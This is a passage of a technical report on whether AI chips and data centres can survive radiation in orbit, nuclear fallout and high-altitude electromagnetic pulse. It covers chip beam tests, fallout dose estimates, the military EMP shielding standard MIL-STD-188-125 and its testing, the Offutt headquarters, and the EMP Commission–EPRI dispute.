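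NASA is now testing its High-Performance Spaceflight Computing processor, built by Microchip Technology. The design goal was 100 times the capacity of current spaceflight computers. NASA JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that early tests indicate 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. JPL engineers began radiation, heat and shock tests in February 2026, and NASA had not yet certified the chip for flight when it made the announcement in May.

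### The gap in operations per second

The RAD750's instruction counts come from Dhrystone, an old test of integer arithmetic, and are a poor guide to AI performance. AI models mostly multiply and add numbers with fractional parts, which computers store in floating-point formats. AI accelerators run fastest with short formats such as bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number. Older hardened processors lack such formats and do the same work in 32 or 64 bits.

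The RAD750 can complete at most one 32-bit multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, or 0.4 billion operations per second at 200 MHz. Multiplying that peak by 500 gives an estimate of 0.2 trillion for NASA's chip, and Microchip advertised up to 1 trillion bfloat16 operations per second for it in 2024. The table compares these peaks with Google's Trillium, a TPU with a specified peak of 918 trillion bfloat16 operations per second.

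| Chip | Total dose | Peak operations per second | Trillium is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD750 | 1,000 krad | 0.4 billion (32-bit) | 2.3 million times |
| RAD5545 | about 1,000 krad | 3.7 billion (64-bit) | 250,000 times |
| NASA's new processor | not in NASA's announcement | 0.2–1 trillion (16-bit for the higher figure) | 900–4,600 times |
| Trillium TPU | no permanent failure at 15 krad | 918 trillion (16-bit) | – |

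Nvidia's B200 accelerator performs about 2,250 trillion bfloat16 operations per second, which makes each of these gaps about two and a half times wider. Part of the gap for the older chips comes from the number format. The B200's bfloat16 speed is more than 5 million times the RAD750's speed, but its 32-bit speed is only roughly 200,000 times as high.

A small language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to produce each token, a word or part of a word. A RAD750 would take at least 40 seconds per token, based on its theoretical peak speed, and the model would not fit in its board's one gigabyte of memory. NASA's new processor can do arithmetic fast enough to run such a model, though its memory would probably limit the speed.

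The gap is much smaller if the chip only has to work in orbit. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), Starlink satellites use a hardened version of AMD's Versal, a programmable chip made with a 7-nanometre process. By AMD's specifications, the largest space-grade Versal performs roughly 100 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, about one-eighteenth of Trillium's 8-bit peak. AMD sells the space-grade Versal for use in the natural radiation of space, and a rating for orbit does not imply that the chip would survive a gamma flash. The same paper rules out hardened chips for affordable AI computing in orbit because they cost more, run slower and lag several manufacturing generations behind.

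### Commercial AI chips in beams and in orbit

Google hopes to do without hardened chips in Project Suncatcher, which would put TPUs on solar-powered satellites that fly close together and exchange data by laser. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes an example with 81 satellites inside a radius of 1 km, at an altitude of 650 km. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, each chip would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

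To find out whether a TPU could withstand that, they put a working Trillium in a 67 MeV proton beam at a cyclotron in Davis, California. The 8 cm wide beam, aimed from below to avoid the main heatsink, covered both the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the kind of model behind current chatbots. The memory began to show irregularities after 2 krad. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose they tried on a single chip.

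Errors came much sooner than damage. These are the average doses between events, with the intervals they imply at 150 rad a year:

| Event | Average dose per event | Interval in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | 14–20 rad | 5–7 weeks |
| Memory error that the code cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months |
| Crash due to the host server's memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
| Crash due to the host server's processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
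| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

For a chip that answers one request per second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that silent errors would affect about one in 3 million answers, which they consider probably acceptable. Errors are a bigger concern in training. In a run on 10,000 such chips, a silent error would occur somewhere about every six minutes and an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 minutes. Many silent errors might do no harm, but one could spread through the shared calculation. They leave the effect on training to further study.

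A chip can pass a proton test and still latch up when a cosmic ray hits it, because protons rarely deposit charge as densely as heavy ions do. Heavy-ion tests are hard to arrange, partly because most available ions cannot get through the packaging and memory stacks of a large chip. *A European high-capacity 100 MeV-per-nucleon heavy-ion facility for electronics irradiation* (2026), a design report for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, finds that demand for beam time far exceeds supply. The proposed facility would add about 1,900 hours a year, increasing Europe's current supply by half, and its ions would penetrate further.

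Other groups have tested smaller devices. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test in Kraków of Tensil, an open-source accelerator design, on a programmable Zynq UltraScale+ chip. Such chips are closer to what small satellites carry today than to data-centre hardware.

A few data-centre GPUs have now flown in space. In November 2025 the US start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100. A month later the company reported that the H100 had run Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and trained a small language model on Shakespeare. This is good evidence that an unhardened GPU can do useful work in low orbit for weeks, but it doesn't establish error rates over years, for which Google's beam test remains the better source.

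### A nuclear burst among the satellites

Google's figure of 750 rad assumes only natural radiation in orbit. A nuclear explosion in space would add an immediate burst of X-rays and then, as after Starfish Prime, a belt of trapped electrons from the bomb's radioactive debris.

*Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026), a preprint by researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, models a 1-megaton burst 500 km above the South Atlantic. The fullest account of its results is Mediasat's *A Nuclear Blast Could Disable Nearly All Low-Orbit Satellites* (2026). In the model, X-rays from the burst disable only 2.9% of the 13,306 spacecraft active in January 2026. The radiation belt created by the burst disables about a quarter within a day, 78% within three days and roughly 98% within a week.

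The dose at which a satellite fails is an assumption in the model. Tripling it delays failure only slightly, with 97% of spacecraft still failing within 15 days. Higher tolerance makes more difference against a smaller bomb. After a 10-kiloton burst, 92% fail within a year at the lower threshold and 19% at the higher one. A burst over the South Atlantic is close to the worst case, while bursts near the magnetic equator over parts of the Indian Ocean and Indonesia create no lasting radiation belt, because the electrons run down into the atmosphere.

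Other estimates differ, sometimes widely. RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025) also covers immediate and delayed radiation. HSToday, a security news site, reports from RAND's work that a burst of only 110 kilotons could immediately put about 20% of low-orbit satellites at risk and that the radiation could last for years. The preprint gives a seventh of that share for a bomb nine times as powerful. Part of the difference may be that RAND's figure counts satellites at risk, while the preprint's counts satellites disabled. *Radiation-Induced Dark Counts for Silicon Single-Photon Detectors in Space* (2021) gives a lifetime of roughly 100 days for belts that affect low orbits. It also puts the electron flux in medium and geostationary orbits at a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the low-orbit level. Aerospace America quotes a 2010 warning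 from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency that some of the physics is "imprecisely known". The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its percentages are less exact than they look.

The chips in a Suncatcher satellite might survive longer than those in most satellites, because an electron needs about 5 MeV to get through 10 mm of aluminium and most electrons from fission debris have less energy than that. Stopping them does produce some X-rays that get through. But the solar panels and laser terminals have to face outward. If the panels failed, the satellite could not power even an undamaged TPU, and nobody could go up to replace the panels. Satellites flying 100 to 200 metres apart might also collide if they could no longer steer.

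Sources disagree on whether anyone plans such a burst. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, Newsweek, November 2026) cites German media reports that Russia could launch a nuclear-armed satellite within two months. The Kremlin called the reports unfounded. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Newsweek he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit.

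### Fallout on the ground: people and chips compared

On the ground, computers outside the zone of heavy blast damage would receive most of their radiation from fallout, which loses its strength quickly. *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, another chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's handbook, gives a rule of thumb: for every sevenfold increase in time, the dose rate falls tenfold. A slightly more exact form, with t in hours after the explosion and R₁ the dose rate at one hour, is:

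R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

Adding up the dose from one hour onward means integrating this expression:

Total dose = ∫₁^∞ R₁ t^(−1.2) dt = R₁ / 0.2 = 5 R₁

The total dose is thus at most five times the hourly reading at one hour, however long anyone stays. The handbook's tables, which follow the measured decay more closely, give 4.2 times instead of 5, so the formula overestimates the dose. It also assumes that all the fallout lands within the first hour, and people receive a smaller dose where it lands later.

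*Radiological Dose Assessments*, a chapter of *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, uses an example of very heavy fallout, with a dose rate of 1,000 rad per hour one hour after detonation. Anything left in the open there would absorb about 5,000 rad in total, roughly half of it in the first day. About 40 cm of concrete or 60 cm of packed earth provides a protection factor of 100, which means that people inside would receive a hundredth of the outdoor dose, or about 50 rad.

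Without treatment, a dose of about 400 rad over a short time kills around half of people, and radiation sickness becomes common above 100 rad. At 50 rad most people would feel nothing, though their risk of cancer would rise somewhat. A dose of 50 rad is trivial for the chips, since it is a fortieth of the dose at which Trillium's memory first showed irregularities. The error rates from the proton test should not apply to fallout, because its gamma rays spread their energy thinly and seldom flip single bits.

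If the fallout were three times as heavy, the operators would receive 150 rad and some would fall ill, but the chips beside them would have absorbed less than a tenth of the dose that caused problems in Trillium's memory. People and chips behind the same wall receive similar doses, and at any wall thickness people fall ill before the chips fail. In the original example, a server hall that nobody entered would need a protection factor of only 2.5 to stay under 2 krad, while the control room and sleeping quarters would need the full 100.

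Outdoor repairs increase the imbalance. The handbook's table puts the dose rate in the example at 23 rad per hour after one day and 10 after two. An operator who spent one hour at a broken cooling tower the day after the attack would receive nearly half the dose of the whole stay indoors. An eight-hour job on the following day would add up to 80 rad. After two weeks the rate falls to about 1 rad per hour, and repairs become tolerable. Being able to keep pumps, filters and generators under cover, or to shut down for two weeks, would help a site more than any change of processor.

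The inference that a shielded site needs protected operators more than hardened chips is therefore strong for fallout. It is weaker for a shallow bunker built to survive a nearby nuclear burst, because the initial gamma rays penetrate more than those from fallout, and a room safe enough for people might still admit a pulse that crashes the servers. More concrete is the obvious remedy there too, since switching to hardened chips would give up most of the computing speed the bunker was meant to protect.

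## The military EMP standards, from 1990 to the revision of 2021

More concrete does little against an electromagnetic pulse. The US military leaves its computers as they are and builds the protection into the facility around them. Its standard for this protection, MIL-STD-188-125, dates from 1990. The 1998 version for fixed sites is public and detailed enough to estimate what shielding a large AI data centre would involve.

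### The versions, and what is secret

The Department of Defense began writing standards for nuclear effects in the early 1980s. *Nuclear Environments and Effects Standards* (Scott and Rooney, 2018) names MIL-STD-2169 as the first. It defines the high-altitude pulse that every military service must design against, and its contents are secret.

MIL-STD-188-125 sets out how engineers should protect ground sites against high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). EverySpec's *MIL-STD-188/125* (1990), an entry in an online library of military standards, dates the original to 26 June 1990. The Department of Defense revised the standard in 1994 and later split it into two parts, both titled *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities*. Part 1 (1998) covers fixed sites, and Part 2 (1999) covers transportable systems, which may consist of several separately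 shielded units joined by cables. A supporting handbook, MIL-HDBK-423, explains how to plan, design and maintain the protection at fixed sites.

The current version of Part 1 is revision 1A. GlobalSpec's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021) dates it to 31 March 2021 and lists its distribution as controlled. Standards.ie's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021) dates it to 1 July and offers only a two-page document. The public summary suggests the approach has changed little. Revision 1A still refers to the secret waveform, sets performance limits without prescribing a design, and requires periodic retesting.

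In 2018 Scott and Rooney described recent changes to the layout of the protection, the test methods and a few of the pass/fail criteria, including a new appendix on small shielded enclosures. These changes presumably went into 1A. The requirements below come from the 1998 text, so some of the numbers may be out of date.

A contractor can build and test to the 1998 text without knowing the secret threat, because the text gives public limits based on it, in decibels and amperes. But outsiders cannot check how much safety margin the limits leave, and the military may also classify the test results for a particular site.

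### One barrier around ordinary computers

Builders enclose all the equipment the site needs in one continuous metal shield and fit a protective device at every point of entry. Together, these form the barrier. Equipment inside it needs no special resistance to EMP, so operators can install commercial servers, including AI accelerators, and replace them every few years without redesigning the protection.

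The equipment that needs protection includes generators, power distribution and cooling as well as computers. The site must be able to generate enough electricity for its mission without the grid. Baker notes in *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities* that the standard applies to data processing centres in both new and existing buildings, but that it assumes the long-distance links between sites will survive. A site could therefore meet the standard and still lose contact with its users.

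Some equipment cannot work inside a metal box. The 1998 text gives radio antennas and evaporative heat exchangers, such as cooling towers, as examples. Designers have to protect this equipment separately with local shielding, surge protection or sturdier components, or by moving the sensitive circuits behind the barrier. A cooling tower's fans, for example, could stay outside while their electronic controls moved inside.

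The requirements are strict because the intended users cannot tolerate even a short interruption. A missile-warning centre that takes ten minutes to restart may miss an attack. Most AI work could resume after a restart, from a saved copy if necessary, so a data centre might accept a weaker barrier that prevented damage but allowed crashes. The 1998 text describes the stricter level of protection as unique to the military, and US civilian guidelines include less demanding levels.

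### How much the shield must block

Shielding effectiveness compares the signal that an antenna receives without the shield to the signal it receives through the shield:

SE = 20 × log₁₀(V without shield / V with shield)

The result is in decibels, and every additional 20 dB means a field ten times weaker. The standard gives the required minimum as a graph. Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015), a trade guide, reads the graph as 20 dB at 10 kilohertz, rising to 70 dB at 20 megahertz, and then 80 dB from 20 megahertz to 1 gigahertz. The text of the standard confirms the frequency ranges and separately requires 80 dB at 1 gigahertz for pipes and vents. The 70 dB figure comes only from the trade guide. WBDG simplifies the requirement to at least 80 dB across the bands, which overstates it at low frequencies.

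The lower requirement at low frequencies makes physical sense. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal more easily than quickly changing ones, but they induce less voltage. A field that changes ten times more slowly induces a tenth of the voltage in a given loop of wire.

The standard suggests steel or copper for the shield and allows other materials if they perform well enough. Large plates block high frequencies easily, so most leaks occur at the joints. According to WBDG, builders commonly use mild steel and must weld every seam continuously, because pinholes let high frequencies through and debris in a weld adds electrical resistance. The standard recommends that inspectors test the seams during shield construction, before other work covers them.

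### Doors, pipes and air vents

The standard requires two shielded doors in series so that people can enter without opening a gap in the shield. An interlock must keep at least one door closed except in an emergency. WBDG describes the usual seal as a metal blade on the door that pushes into a strip of springy metal fingers on the frame.

The passage between the doors can add protection by acting as a waveguide below cutoff. A metal tube carries only waves above a cutoff frequency, which depends on the tube's cross-section. Waves below the cutoff die away exponentially. The standard requires the passage to be at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section, so one that is 1.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high has to be about 12 metres long. Its cutoff is about 71 megahertz. The passage itself weakens lower frequencies, so the standard exempts its doors from the magnetic-field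 requirement. Higher frequencies can travel along the passage, so the doors have to block them.

Pipes and air ducts use the same principle on a smaller scale. The standard requires a cutoff of at least 1.5 gigahertz and enough length to weaken a 1-gigahertz wave by 80 dB. If f is the frequency of the wave, f_c the cutoff and c the speed of light, the loss in decibels per metre is:

A = 8.69 × (2π f_c / c) × √(1 − (f / f_c)²)

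For a 1.5 GHz cutoff and a 1 GHz wave, the first factor is 273 and the square root is 0.745. Their product is an attenuation of about 203 dB per metre, so the tube needs to be about 39 cm long to provide 80 dB.

The cutoff also limits the width. For a round pipe, the widest allowed inside diameter D is:

D = 1.841 × c / (π f_c) ≈ 117 mm

Ventilation requires much wider openings than this, so the ducts pass air through a metal honeycomb of narrow tubes, which the standard calls a waveguide array.

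A wire pushed through one of these tubes would defeat its shielding, because the wire and tube act as a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff frequency. The standard allows optical fibre through the tubes but requires builders to fill them or cap their ends, so that nobody later threads a metal cable through by mistake.

Both calculations assume that the pipe contains air. Radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water, so a water-filled pipe of this width would have a cutoff of about 170 megahertz, and a 1-gigahertz wave could enter it. The water would weaken the wave by roughly 45 dB per metre, so a metal section about two metres long could still provide enough attenuation. The acceptance test measures leakage at each pipe and would show whether the section was long enough.

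### Cooling a large AI hall through the shield

Water flowing through a 117 mm pipe at 2.5 metres per second amounts to about 27 litres, or 27 kilograms, per second. If the water warms by 10 kelvin on its way through the hall, the heat it removes is:

27 kg/s × 4,186 J per kg per kelvin × 10 K ≈ 1.1 megawatts

This is enough for about 11 racks at 100 kilowatts each. Each circuit needs one pipe in and another out. The standard's design objective is fewer than 20 pipe entries, so at most nine circuits would fit, with a total capacity of about 10 megawatts. That would leave one entry for fuel, drinking water, drains and fire sprinklers. A 100-megawatt hall would need nearly 180 pipes of this size for cooling alone.

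The standard permits wider pipes if they contain a waveguide array, so a large shielded hall could still be possible despite these numbers. A pipe 600 mm across has 26 times the area of a 117 mm pipe. Even if the walls of the array took up a tenth of that area, one pair of such pipes would remove about 27 megawatts under the same conditions. Four pairs would remove more than 100 megawatts with only eight cooling entries. The array would resist the flow, so the pumps would have to work harder.

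Where an array is impractical, the standard allows a wide, open pipe at least five diameters long, provided a second metal barrier encloses the piping inside the building. The piping's own metal walls can serve as this barrier.

The number of pipes therefore does not limit the size of a shielded AI hall. The equipment they connect to is a greater problem. Cooling towers for 100 megawatts have to stand outdoors, and each fan, sensor and control on them needs its own protection against the pulse, as does any outdoor pump.

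### Filters, surge arresters and test pulses

Long metal cables bring in far more energy than small holes in the shield do. For ordinary voice and data lines, the standard therefore requires operators to convert the signals to light outside the barrier and bring them in on metal-free optical fibre. AI data centres already use fibre for their outside connections, so this requirement would change little for them. Converters outside the barrier need separate protection if the mission depends on them.

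Power still has to enter through metal conductors. At the barrier, each conductor passes through a surge arrester and a filter. The arrester conducts only above a certain voltage, and then it diverts current to the shield. The filter lets through the slow alternating current of the mains and blocks the fast part of the pulse that gets past the arrester. A feeder from the grid must run underground for at least the last 16 metres before the barrier.

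Engineers test the devices by injecting pulses of current from outside and measuring what gets through. For each wire of a grid connection, the standard prescribes three pulses, which roughly match the three parts of a HEMP:

| Pulse | Peak current | Rise time | Duration at half peak | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (like E1) | 2,500 A | up to 20 nanoseconds | 500–550 nanoseconds | no more than 10 A inside, no damage |
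| Intermediate (like E2) | 250 A | up to 1.5 microseconds | 3–5 milliseconds | no damage or loss of performance |
| Long (like E3) | 1,000 A | up to 0.2 seconds | 20–25 seconds | no damage or loss of performance |

The filter also has to slow the pulse down. A current that rises to 2,500 amperes in 20 nanoseconds changes at an average of 125 billion amperes per second. The limit inside is 10 million amperes per second, a factor of 12,500 lower. Copper data lines connect to more delicate circuits, so their limits are tighter. Each wire is tested with at least 500 amperes, and no more than a tenth of an ampere may remain.

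A transformer placed ahead of the arrester and filter can protect against the long pulse. WBDG recommends connecting its windings in the delta-wye pattern, which separates the electrical ground of the power line from that of the building, so E3 currents cannot pass directly between them. It warns that private companies running the grids on military bases have increasingly chosen the wye-wye pattern, which carries more load for less money but makes the bases more vulnerable to E3.

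A large AI site would also have to bring its power through the barrier at high voltage and step it down with transformers inside. Supplying 100 megawatts at 480 volts takes about 120,000 amperes in each phase, all of which would have to pass through filters. At 13,800 volts, the current drops to about 4,200 amperes.

The generators could be in a separate shielded building, because the standard allows power cables to run between two shielded buildings without filters if a continuous metal conduit encloses them. For heavy power cables in the widest class of conduit, the run can be up to 1,200 metres. WBDG calls this kind of enclosure cumbersome and expensive. The generator building would still need air. Diesel engines producing 100 megawatts burn roughly 20 tonnes of fuel an hour and take in about 125 cubic metres of air per second. Drawing in that air at 5 metres per second would take about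 25 square metres of honeycomb panels, and the exhaust and the engines' radiators would need more.

### Testing, and why an untested shield counts for little

Ordinary servers work equally well with or without a shield, so a worn door seal or a badly fitted filter may go unnoticed until the pulse arrives. Interference Technology cautions that laboratory measurements on samples about three inches across are a questionable guide to a whole enclosure because they leave out the seams. One untreated power wire could let in thousands of amperes where the limit is ten, however thick the steel around it.

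The standard requires an acceptance test near the end of construction, before the government takes over the building. Testers divide the shield into squares no more than 3.05 metres on a side. They place a transmitting antenna on one side of each square and a receiving antenna on the other, then test at 380 or more frequencies with the antennas in each of two orientations. They also test every door, vent, pipe and cable entry.

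A shield passes if its readings do not fall below the required curve at three consecutive frequencies and no more than 10% of the readings in any tenfold range of frequency are below it. Contractors must repair and retest any defect.

For a hall 100 metres long, 60 metres wide and 6 metres high, testing the walls and roof would take about 870 squares and 660,000 readings, excluding the entries. Instruments take the readings automatically, but people have to move the antennas and keep a path clear along the inside of the shield. The receiving antenna normally stands a metre from the metal, so racks against the walls would obstruct later tests.

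A second round, the verification test, takes place once the equipment is running. In continuous-wave immersion, which is one part of the test, testers expose the building to weak radio waves at one frequency after another and measure the fields and currents inside. They then scale up these measurements to calculate what the full pulse would do. Scaling works for plain metal, which weakens strong and weak fields in the same proportion, but not for surge arresters, which conduct only at high voltage. Testers therefore also inject full-strength pulses into the power and signal lines while the computers operate.

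To calculate the effect of a pulse, engineers also need to know how the waves at different frequencies line up in time, which is hard to measure. Scott and Rooney report that the revised test procedure lets engineers estimate this timing from the strength of the signals.

The verification test is good evidence about the barrier but weaker evidence about equipment outside it. For equipment that needs special protection, the standard requires engineers to multiply the estimated induced current by ten to cover uncertainties such as the conductivity of the ground. No fixed site built to the standard has been exposed to a real high-altitude explosion, because such tests ended long before 1990.

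The protection can weaken after a site passes its test, because steel corrodes, seals wear and later work can put new holes in the shield. The site must have a built-in system that detects significant leaks, and technicians must retest the protection at least every seven years. Staff must also label the parts that the protection depends on and retest any area where somebody has cut through the shield.

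The official claim is that Cheyenne Mountain is HEMP-certified. If the certification follows this standard, it should be based on dated measurements and repeat tests, even though none have been published. The equivalent evidence for a commercial data centre would be a full test report less than seven years old. A steel-lined room without such a report does not belong in the EMP-tested grade.

### The Strategic Command headquarters at Offutt

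The most prominent recent building with this kind of protection is at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. It is the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, and it replaced a 1957 building with unreliable power and cooling. The replacement became more urgent in December 2010, when a water main next to the old headquarters burst, flooding key server rooms and cutting off power throughout the building.

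The DoD Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Strategic Command Facility Construction Project* (2018) describes the project's cost increases and delays. Congress approved $564 million, but the bids came in about $200 million above the government's estimate. The planners cut a floor, several sections of the building and two diesel generators from the design before awarding a $524.4 million construction contract in August 2012. By February 2018 the project's cost had reached $617.1 million, and completion was 29 months late. Mould in the air ducts caused an eight-month delay.

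The EMP filters also "failed at a high rate" at an inspection in May 2016, and the Army Corps of Engineers demanded a plan to correct them. The audit does not attribute any particular part of the delay to the filters. The episode is strong evidence for testing, because without testing, a purpose-built military site would have gone into service with many of its new filters defective.

In *USSTRATCOM's new home nears completion*, an Army article, Hignight (2018) quotes the resident engineer describing the shield as "a three-story building" in a steel box inside a foundation. The shield covers only part of the 916,000-square-foot (85,000-square-metre) headquarters. Construction Magazine calls the shielded operations centre a building within a building. *USSTRATCOM Command and Control Facility*, a page by the architects, HDR, lists two secure data centres separately from the shielded centre and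 does not specify whether they are behind the same barrier.

The amount of computing is also unclear. *USSTRATCOM Replacement Facility*, by Kiewit, one of the builders, mentions more than 800,000 square feet of raised floor. This is most of the building and includes offices for over 3,700 people, so it does not indicate how much area the servers occupy. Neither does the 650 miles of cable that the Omaha Daily Record reported at the building's dedication. The newspaper's headline put the total cost at $1.3 billion, about twice the construction figure. The difference presumably went mostly on computers, communications and furnishings.

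HDR, the designer, says the operations centre can keep running for up to two weeks after its supporting facilities are destroyed. This is a useful benchmark for a shielded site, though it does not come from a published test. Hignight claims that the headquarters could keep operating through an F-5 tornado, but HDR gives the structure's wind rating as 140 miles per hour, and the winds in an F-5 tornado exceed 260. The operations centre belongs in the EMP-tested grade if it passed its final tests. Neither HDR nor Hignight claims that the building could withstand a nuclear blast.

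### What shielding costs

Advocates of EMP protection often say that it adds 1 to 5% to the cost of a new building and several times as much to an existing one. They seldom itemise the costs, so these percentages are weak evidence. The published totals for Offutt do not separate the shield from the rest of the building. At 5% of the construction cost, the shield would have cost about $31 million, much less than the $200 million gap between the bids and the government's estimate.

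A percentage based on military offices would in any case be a poor guide to the cost of shielding AI data centres, which contain far more expensive equipment per square metre. By common industry estimates, a fully equipped AI data centre costs around $40 billion per gigawatt, or $4 billion for 100 megawatts. The hall in the testing example has about 13,900 square metres of walls, roof and floor and could hold a thousand 100-kilowatt racks, for a total of 100 megawatts. To add 5%, or $200 million, the shield would have to cost more than $14,000 per square metre, including doors, filters and tests, which seems unlikely for the hall alone. Shielded generators and protected cooling equipment would add to the cost, as would a delay of several months while accelerators worth billions of dollars sat idle.

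Retrofitting is harder because the shield has to be continuous, including under the floor. In a working data centre, contractors would have to move the racks, cut every pipe and cable that crosses the new barrier, and fit a protective device at each crossing. WBDG describes kits of standard wall, floor and ceiling panels that can turn part of an existing building into a shielded room.

It also suggests combining several weaker layers, such as reinforced concrete, metal foil on the walls and shielded cabinets, and says this can cost much less than shielding a whole building, but gives no prices. The saving is plausible. However, the protection from each layer does not simply add up, since one cable can bypass them all, so the owner would have to test the combination.

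Protecting only a small part of a site would avoid much of the expense. A single pair of 117 mm water pipes could cool 11 racks at 100 kilowatts each in a shielded room. Those racks could run several copies of a large AI model, and a generator of about 1.5 megawatts could power the racks and their cooling.

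## The dispute since 2001 over how ordinary computers would fare in an EMP

American specialists have argued since the 2001 budget year over whether ordinary servers would mostly survive a high-altitude EMP (HEMP). If they would, a data centre might need only spare parts and a large fuel tank instead of a steel shield. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*, Congress created the EMP Commission that year after several experts warned that civilian infrastructure and the armed forces were vulnerable. The Commission, which reported in 2004, 2008 and 2017, expected widespread failure. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose members collect about 90% of US electric utility revenue, expected patchier damage in the best-known opposing study, from 2019.

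Most of the argument is about the electricity grid. The dispute also matters for data centres because the tests show how electronics respond to a pulse, and because the length of a blackout determines how long a site would have to run on its own fuel.

### The case for widespread failure

The EMP Commission set out its case most fully in its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008). It argued that E1 would make some fraction of control systems malfunction at the same moment across a huge area, not that a pulse would destroy every computer. Engineers design networks to withstand only a few failures at a time. A grid can collapse if it suddenly loses 1% of its load, and very likely will if it loses more than 10%. The Commission expected losses above 10% and considered a collapse in the exposed region virtually certain. Some large components take up to a year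 to obtain, so parts of the grid could be out for months or longer.

Baker (2017), a scientist on the Commission's staff, made a similar argument in *EMP Knots Untied*. He wrote that EMP "does not affect every system" but that limited failures would spread through the connections between systems. He also wrote that the uncertainty about which equipment would fail spans orders of magnitude.

The Commission forecast milder effects on telecommunications, whose servers and routers resemble those in a data centre. In one simulated attack on the eastern United States, only about 4% of calls got through at first in the worst-hit area. Service returned to normal within about ten days, provided there was no long power cut.

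The National Coordinating Center for Communications quotes a stronger warning from the Commission's 2017 report, which described a "present and continuing existential threat" from cyber and EMP attacks and solar storms. However, in the published version, *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018), the members wrote that they could not complete everything Congress had asked for. Their mandate had ended in June 2017, and the Department of Defense gave them only limited support after that.

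### The case for patchier damage

EPRI (2019) spent three years studying the high-voltage transmission system, with support from more than 60 utilities. Much of the work concerned digital protective relays, small computers that monitor a power line and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. EPRI estimated that E1 would damage or disrupt a relay at about 5% of the line terminals in a large grid, or about 15% in a stronger version of the scenario.

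EPRI's later summary, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, reports that E3 alone could black out several states but would be too brief to overheat transformers on a wide scale. It adds that damage to electronics from E1 could significantly slow the recovery. According to Power Magazine, EPRI concluded that the research did not support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting many months to years. Randy Horton, who led the work, told Utility Dive that the research also did not support the often-repeated claim that nine out of ten Americans would die.

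In the EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said he did not want people to conclude that EPRI had "solved the HEMP problem", because its study covered only transmission. EPRI later reported preliminary findings that E1 could cause wide-scale damage or disruption in the lower-voltage distribution systems that serve customers.

Both sides therefore expect a HEMP to damage some electronics and leave others working. They disagree mainly about what share would be damaged, how far the failures would spread and how long repairs would take.

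### What the tests found

The Commission exposed four industrial control systems to pulses in a simulator, increasing the strength in eight steps, and all four malfunctioned. The faults ranged from upset, which a restart fixes, to damage that required new parts. The same pulse could upset one port on a device, destroy another and leave a third unaffected. A controller sometimes reported normal temperatures and voltages as abnormal, or showed a switch as on when it was off. Ethernet equipment like that in office networks was damaged even by fairly weak pulses.

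The Commission's statement that every system failed is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test was meant to find the level at which failures began. The published summary gives neither the field strengths nor the number of units upset or destroyed. The simulator's pulses also lasted too long, which could exaggerate the effects, but it had no room for the long cables found in real buildings, and leaving them out could understate the effects.

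In other tests, engineers injected pulses directly into cables. Desktop computers and the terminals of remote control systems were the most easily upset or damaged, especially through their RS-232 ports, an old type of serial connection. Of the electronic devices tested, protective relays were the toughest. For most types of equipment, the Commission tested only one or two samples, from one or two manufacturers.

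All the electronic equipment except the RS-232 ports withstood interference at the levels its manufacturer claimed, but E1 would exceed those levels. Common commercial standards require servers and network equipment to withstand fast bursts of only about 0.5 to 1 kilovolt (kV) on their cables, though manufacturers may build in more tolerance.

Rooney, Bollen and colleagues (2020) got more encouraging results in tests for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reported in *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP*. They exposed four unprotected relays of three models to fields of 74 to 90 kV per metre, well above the 50 kV per metre of the IEC waveform. One relay's display froze, but none of the four was damaged. The only cable attached was the battery power line, so the test mainly showed that the field does little harm to such equipment without long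 wires to collect it.

Testers also injected pulses into the relays' cables, with and without surge protection in the rack. With protection, two of the three models survived the highest military test level without upset. The third failed, but only at more than five times the level that damaged it without protection.

| Tests by | Equipment | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMP Commission | Four control systems | Pulsed field, eight rising steps | All malfunctioned; some upset, some damage |
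| EMP Commission | Desktop computers of several models | Injected pulses | Among the most easily upset or damaged |
| EMP Commission | Servers, routers, Ethernet switches and telephone equipment | Pulsed field | Some equipment restarted itself; some needed new parts, such as Ethernet cards |
| Rooney and colleagues | Four unprotected relays | 74–90 kV per metre | One upset, no damage |
| Rooney and colleagues | Three relay models with surge protection | Injected pulses, up to the military maximum | Two models unaffected, one failed |

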